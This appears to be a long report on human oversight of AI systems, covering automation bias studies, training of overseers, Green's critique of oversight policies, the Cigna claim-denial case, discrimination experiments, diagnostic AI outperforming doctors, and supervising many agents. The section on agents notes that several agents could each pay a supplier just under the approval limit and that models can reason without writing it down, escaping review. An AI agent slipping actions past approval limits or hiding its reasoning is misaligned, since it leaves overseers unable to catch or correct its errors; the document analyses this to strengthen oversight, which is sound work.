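Experience made little difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. It made a large difference when the AI was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. The study began with ten correct suggestions to make the product seem credible. Real training often begins the same way, with a few easy examples that the AI handles perfectly. Trainers could avoid this by including an AI error in the first few cases.

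Other studies support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents at a higher level of training seemed much less vulnerable to automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If half of the junior residents accepted a wrong estimate, that ratio would imply that about 8% of the senior residents did too. The study had only 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of scans, so the true effect could be much smaller.

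*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. Overall, the tutors were less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions. The two groups did about equally well on the same items without suggestions, so the tutors seem to have been better at rejecting wrong suggestions but not at the task itself. That advantage disappeared when the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text.

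Experts can also reject AI advice they should accept. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. Some strong teams ignored good advice, while some weak teams accepted bad advice, and middling teams had the best balance between accepting and rejecting it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites the 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues for similarly mixed evidence. Clinicians seem to rely less on technology as they gain confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

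Employers should select overseers by testing how well candidates can tell wrong AI outputs from correct ones, rather than simply appointing the most senior person. Someone who does badly on this test may still be excellent at the job without AI.

AI can also help people build the expertise that oversight depends on. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who practised with AI help and then worked without it were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people who never had AI help. The gain is modest, and the experiment didn't test whether these people would catch a wrong AI diagnosis. But it suggests that AI need not erode skills if people train with it and then work alone.

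### Overseeing AI agents

The evidence on training is weakest for people who supervise AI agents, although they may need training most. An agent can take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, and the mistake may be in a step that left no visible trace.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on several tasks, some of which contained defects that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the agents' output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot. A visible failure could make them look more carefully, but the effect didn't always last.

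The study didn't test training, but it does suggest what to teach. Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates benefit payments, and the program runs without errors on ten ordinary claims. Running it on ten more ordinary claims would add almost no evidence that it works, even though it would feel diligent. A trained overseer would instead test the claims most likely to break it, such as one from a person who changed jobs halfway through the month. This skill is more specific than "always verify", an instruction that didn't help Skitka's students much.

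*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two kinds of training. The first teaches people what errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output and how to weigh an agent's claims against outside evidence. The second teaches them to recognise when their attention is fading. The paper also suggests planting known items in an agent's work, as airports plant fictional threats in baggage scans. An overseer who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training.

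These proposals are sensible, but so far they are only proposals. The first is more promising because it resembles the instruction and practice that worked in older experiments. It's harder to be optimistic about self-monitoring, since the people in *Looks Fine to Me* were just as confident when they had missed a defect, and 93% of the staff on the half-day face course thought they had improved. People who are bad at judging their own performance may not notice that their attention has lapsed, but a planted error would reveal it.

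### How long the effects last

These experiments don't show how much overseers will remember six months after training. Skitka tested students straight after a five-minute practice session, and Bahner and colleagues tested theirs later in the same session as the training. The three-day face course held its final tests the day after it ended. If the benefit of hearing about automation bias halves within a month, overseers who get an annual refresher would have very little of that benefit for most of the year.

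The evidence on whether training transfers to new systems is mostly discouraging. If practice with missed faults doesn't help people catch wrong diagnoses from the same machine, it probably won't help them much with a different one. The face course showed the same problem on a smaller scale, as improvement on clear photos didn't carry over to casework images. A general lesson on automation bias might transfer better because it is about people rather than one system, but Skitka's students used only one system.

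An update can change how a familiar system performs. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people used an automated aid whose reliability changed during the experiment. Their trust didn't follow the changes, even though they got immediate feedback on how well they were doing with the aid. Overseers are therefore unlikely to notice that an updated model has become worse at one type of case unless their employer tells them.

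Until there is better evidence, the best training an employer can offer is probably a short explanation of automation bias, followed by practice on the actual system. The practice should include every important type of failure and plenty of correct outputs, with feedback after each case. Each part has a reasonable basis, but nobody appears to have tested them together on working overseers. The training should also be short enough to repeat, since its effects may fade quickly.

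An employer with 100 overseers could run the missing experiment itself. It would train a random half of them now and the other half in four months. After three months, everyone would review 30 wrong outputs and 30 correct ones, without knowing which were which. If people's true catch rates vary by a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, this would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the average catch rate from 60% to 70%. Adding a few cases from a tool that none of them had used would also test whether the training carries over to unfamiliar tools. Everyone would still get the training, and the experiment would require little beyond a few hours of each person's time.

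## What can stop a trained overseer from intervening well?

A fraud officer who can tell a wrong flag from a correct one still needs three things a course doesn't supply: time to open the file, authority to clear the flag and some confidence that clearing it won't end their career. Green (2021) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, arguing that governments should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from bad algorithms.

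### Green's argument

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

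Green cites research in which people mostly failed to correct risky algorithms, even though governments defend these algorithms by pointing to a person who can correct them. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. US judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually for the worse. If people can't correct the algorithm, an oversight rule leaves the harm in place. Green argues that the rule also makes things worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and giving the agency's leaders a junior employee to blame.

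Green's best example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a risk score that judges used in sentencing. The court allowed the score as long as judges kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Green would replace this reliance on oversight with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council agrees.

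### How strong are the replies?

Green doubts that training can fix the underlying problem, which is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check it. But Green accepts that nobody knows how much oversight could improve, and lists training among the methods researchers should test. Green also cites a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

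An officer can notice that a fraud tool has read somebody else's payslip without being better than the tool at predicting fraud. The objection that overseers predict less accurately than the AI is stronger when they have exactly the same information as the AI and can only offer a second guess.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that training is meant to work alongside other safeguards. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) treats it as one part of a system that also includes fairer software, clear rules on overriding and continuous monitoring. Green's criticism seriously weakens the case for a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process. It applies less to the US federal memo, which also requires agencies to test high-impact AI, monitor it and stop using it if they can't comply. Even so, the most important test for oversight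 is one of the person and the algorithm together before deployment, and Green found no policy that required it.

Another reply is that human review has value beyond accuracy. Suppose a mother loses her benefits because she missed an appointment while her child was in hospital. The system's record is correct, but she needs someone who can listen to her, decide that the rule shouldn't apply and take responsibility for that decision. Green agrees that ethical and contextual decisions need human judgment. A reviewer could therefore be worth having even if they didn't reduce errors. But they need the time and power to do those things, because clicking "approve" all day doesn't provide fairness or accountability.

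Green also argues that even perfect oversight can't make a system that violates people's rights acceptable, and could make the system harder to object to. This is persuasive for some police uses of facial recognition, but it is a weak argument against having a radiologist check software that looks for brain bleeds. Green is right that a human reviewer isn't a sufficient safeguard and that the agency should bear the burden of proof, but the evidence doesn't justify giving up on reviewers who have been shown to catch errors.

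### Too little time

In March 2023, ProPublica reported an extreme case of rushed review at Cigna, a US health insurer whose system let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the investigation found that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

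Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that its PxDx, or "procedure to diagnosis", process speeds up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna also disputed a California lawsuit that made similar accusations (Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*).

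PxDx is more than a decade old and compares billing codes, so it is much simpler than current AI, but the oversight problem is the same. Paying routine claims quickly is a good reason not to read the claims the system approves, but a much weaker reason not to read those it rejects, because a patient may then get the bill.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours, about the full-time work of 30 doctors over those two months. No training course could have given the doctors that time. They also didn't design the process. A former official who helped conceive it told ProPublica that the team had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it.

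Most employers will allow far more than 1.2 seconds, but they can still check whether their staff have enough time. If officers needed six minutes per file to pass their final course test but now have only three, their test scores are weak evidence of how well they review real cases.

### Authority and blame

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, who had chosen to introduce in a mostly Black city a technology known to be less accurate on Black faces.

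Those officers got into trouble for trusting the machine, but in many offices overruling it probably feels riskier. An officer who follows a fraud flag that turns out to be wrong can blame the tool that management bought, but has no such excuse after clearing a flag on a real fraudster.

Paperwork can add to this pressure. Green notes that Allegheny County has required staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent some careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the algorithm the quickest way to finish a case. An employer could balance the incentives by also asking for written reasons in a random tenth of the cases where the officer agrees. It should also promise not to punish a reasonable, documented override that later proves wrong, and keep that promise even when doing so is difficult.

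### Poor information and long quiet periods

An overseer can check only what they can see. If a fraud tool shows an officer only a score of 87 and the words "unusual income pattern", the officer has nothing to check. If it also shows the payslip it read, the officer can notice that the name at the top is wrong.

An explanation of how the AI reached its answer cannot replace that evidence. In one study Green cites, explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

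More accurate AI also makes errors too rare to keep overseers alert. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an officer who reviews 50 cases a day sees two or three errors daily. If it's wrong 0.1% of the time, the officer sees about one error every 20 working days, or 11 a year. That gives the officer very little practice, and each week without an error makes checking seem more like a waste of time. Uber's operator in Tempe looked away under similar conditions. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that designers who automate a job can leave the person overseeing it with "an impossible task".

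Planting errors in the AI's outputs would give the officer a reason to keep checking them. Rotating people between reviewing AI outputs and deciding cases themselves should also help, and would keep their skills up.

### The overseer's own biases

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs.

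The applicants were real people who had done a task earlier. Would-be employees had added up numbers for five minutes, and would-be borrowers had decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. The researchers randomly put them in one of three groups:

- 460 people decided without AI;
- 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality;
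- 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how an applicant's gender and nationality had affected the grade. But people followed the generic AI just as often as others followed the fair one, and their oversight didn't stop it from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before the task, Germans and Italians had tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality.

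In an earlier note, EU Policy Lab (2024) said that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two descriptions are compatible, because people can give both kinds of advice the same small weight.

The experiment is strong evidence that an overseer who knows about a bias may not correct it, but weaker evidence that overseers are unable to. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one on the data that the researchers used to build it (about 91% against 85% for hiring), so people who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow it. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

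More training in recognising bias wouldn't have helped much here, since reviewers could already see the bias on the screen. It might have helped if the employer had told them that gender must not affect the decision. The employer could also remove gender and nationality from what reviewers see, and show them statistics on their own past choices, which EU Policy Lab recommends.

### When the AI is more accurate than the overseer

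A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis may be checking something better than their own. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which asks questions about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results on simulated cases:

| | AI | Physicians |
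|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Consider 100 of the emergency cases. Let $a$ be the number in which only the AI is right, and $b$ the number in which only the doctor is right. However much their mistakes overlap,

$$a - b = 80 - 47 = 33.$$

A doctor who always preferred their own diagnosis would be right in 47 cases, compared with the AI's 80. In the best case for the doctor, $b$ is 20, because the AI is wrong in only 20 cases, and $a$ is 53. To improve on the AI, the doctor would then have to be more than 2.65 times (53 divided by 20) as likely to insist on their own diagnosis when it was right as when it was wrong. If the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, $b$ would be about 9 and $a$ about 42, and the doctor would have to be more than about 4.5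 times as likely.

A doctor in this position shouldn't override the AI just because they would have given a different diagnosis. They need information that the AI didn't have. For example, if a patient's record lists no blood thinners but their daughter arrives with a box of them, the doctor should override the AI with confidence. Training for such a doctor should focus more on finding missing or wrong information than on re-diagnosing every patient from the same notes.

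These results do not show who should make decisions in a clinic. The study compared the AI with individual doctors, not with the specialist teams who would often handle difficult cases. It measured how many diagnoses were correct, so missing a heart attack counted the same as missing a mild infection. A real patient may also be confused or unable to describe the pain, but a doctor can examine them. Even when the diagnosis is correct, the patient still has to decide whether to accept a risky operation.

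The study also didn't test oversight, because it measured the AI alone and doctors without it. An earlier *Science* study, published in April 2026, did include doctors who used AI. In one experiment, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, compared with 34% for doctors without AI and 42% for GPT-4 alone, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Using GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores, but not above its own. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, suggested that the doctors may have deferred to the AI unconsciously. Their good and bad overrides could also have cancelled out.

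The same study tested a newer model on 76 real emergency patients at one US hospital. The model identified the right diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. Xing pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model misdiagnosed. If its errors were concentrated among older patients or people who didn't speak English, a hospital would want doctors to check those patients more carefully, whatever its average accuracy.

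KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next study the tool with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study will test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. That will be much closer to real medicine, but to learn whether doctors should be able to overrule the AI, a hospital would still need to compare patients' outcomes when doctors can overrule it and when they can't.

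### One person and many agents

Supervising AI agents adds a queue. Suppose a clerk oversees several agents that pay invoices. Each agent asks for approval about every 30 minutes, and a proper check takes three minutes on average. With $n$ agents, the clerk is busy for a share $\rho = 3n/30$ of the time. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the standard formula for the average wait is

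$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times 3 \text{ minutes}.$$

| Agents | Share of the clerk's time | Average wait for a check to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

A manager who sees that the clerk is free for 20% of the day might add two more agents, making ten, and bring the whole operation to a halt. The clerk can get it moving again by spending one minute on each request instead of three. The average wait then falls to about 30 seconds, and every figure on the manager's dashboard improves even though the clerk is checking requests less well.

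Several agents can also make the same mistake. If ten agents run on the same model, all ten may misread a supplier's new invoice layout in the same way, and the clerk may take the ten matching results as confirmation. Other problems appear only when someone compares what different agents did. Three agents might each pay the same supplier just under the approval limit, and the clerk would never see an approval request.

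An agent's speed matters most once something has gone wrong. If a clerk takes five minutes to notice a problem and find the stop button, an agent that makes a payment every two seconds will have made 150 payments by then. A one-hour hold on outgoing payments would limit the damage more than faster reactions would. The clerk also can't rely on reading the agent's reasoning to spot problems early, because models can do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

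People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they run tests, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did. The checkpoints that Singapore's IMDA recommends would reduce the number of requests a person has to review, but an employer would still have to decide how many agents one person can supervise. The employer should set that number by experiment, adding agents one at a time, planting errors in their requests, and stopping when the person starts to catch a smaller share of those errors.

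### Training and its alternatives

| Measure | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Not knowing how the AI fails | Lack of time, authority or evidence |
| Better interface | Hidden evidence; overrides that are slow or confusing | Bias and overwork |
| Fewer cases per person | Rushed checks | Overseers who can't recognise an error |
| Independent testing | False confidence in the overseers | Everything, unless someone acts on the results |
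| Not deploying the AI | The AI's errors | The errors people make without it |

Employers have a reason to prefer training to giving overseers more time per case, because training is cheaper. A two-day course for ten officers takes about 160 hours. Giving the same officers two more minutes for each of their 50 daily cases takes nearly 17 hours every day, which adds up to more time than the course within two weeks. But if the officers were rushing, they would probably catch more errors with the extra minutes, and without them much of the course would be wasted.

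Improving the interface is often the most worthwhile fix. Redesigning a screen once helps everyone who uses it, including new staff who haven't been trained yet. Green also sees promise in software that asks people for a preliminary decision before it shows them the AI's suggestion. Training can teach the same habit, but busy people will drop it if the software doesn't enforce it.

Independent testing should come before the others, because it shows which of them an employer needs. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, then testing professionals, and then monitoring them once the system is in use. If trained officers catch errors in a quiet room but miss them at work, they need more time or a better screen. If they miss errors in both places, they need a better course, or the employer needs different people for the job.

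Sometimes an AI system is wrong so often that no overseer is good enough to make it reliable. Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. An investigator who rejected 90% of the wrong matches and never rejected a right one would be doing outstanding work. But out of 100 matches, they would accept the four right ones and almost ten wrong ones, so about 70% of the accepted matches would still be wrong. To get that down to 10%, they would have to reject more than 99.5% of the wrong matches. A police force in that position should stop using the system, or at least never arrest anyone based on a match.

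Green thinks that a trustworthy algorithm should make most of the decisions that need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. When a decision does need discretion, Green would keep it entirely human unless research shows that the algorithm helps. That default is sensible for sentencing but harder to defend in an emergency department if the AI really is right in 80% of cases and the doctor in 47%, because waiting for that research would harm patients. A hospital could reasonably let doctors use the AI as a second opinion during the research, provided that it measured what happened when the doctor and the AI disagreed.
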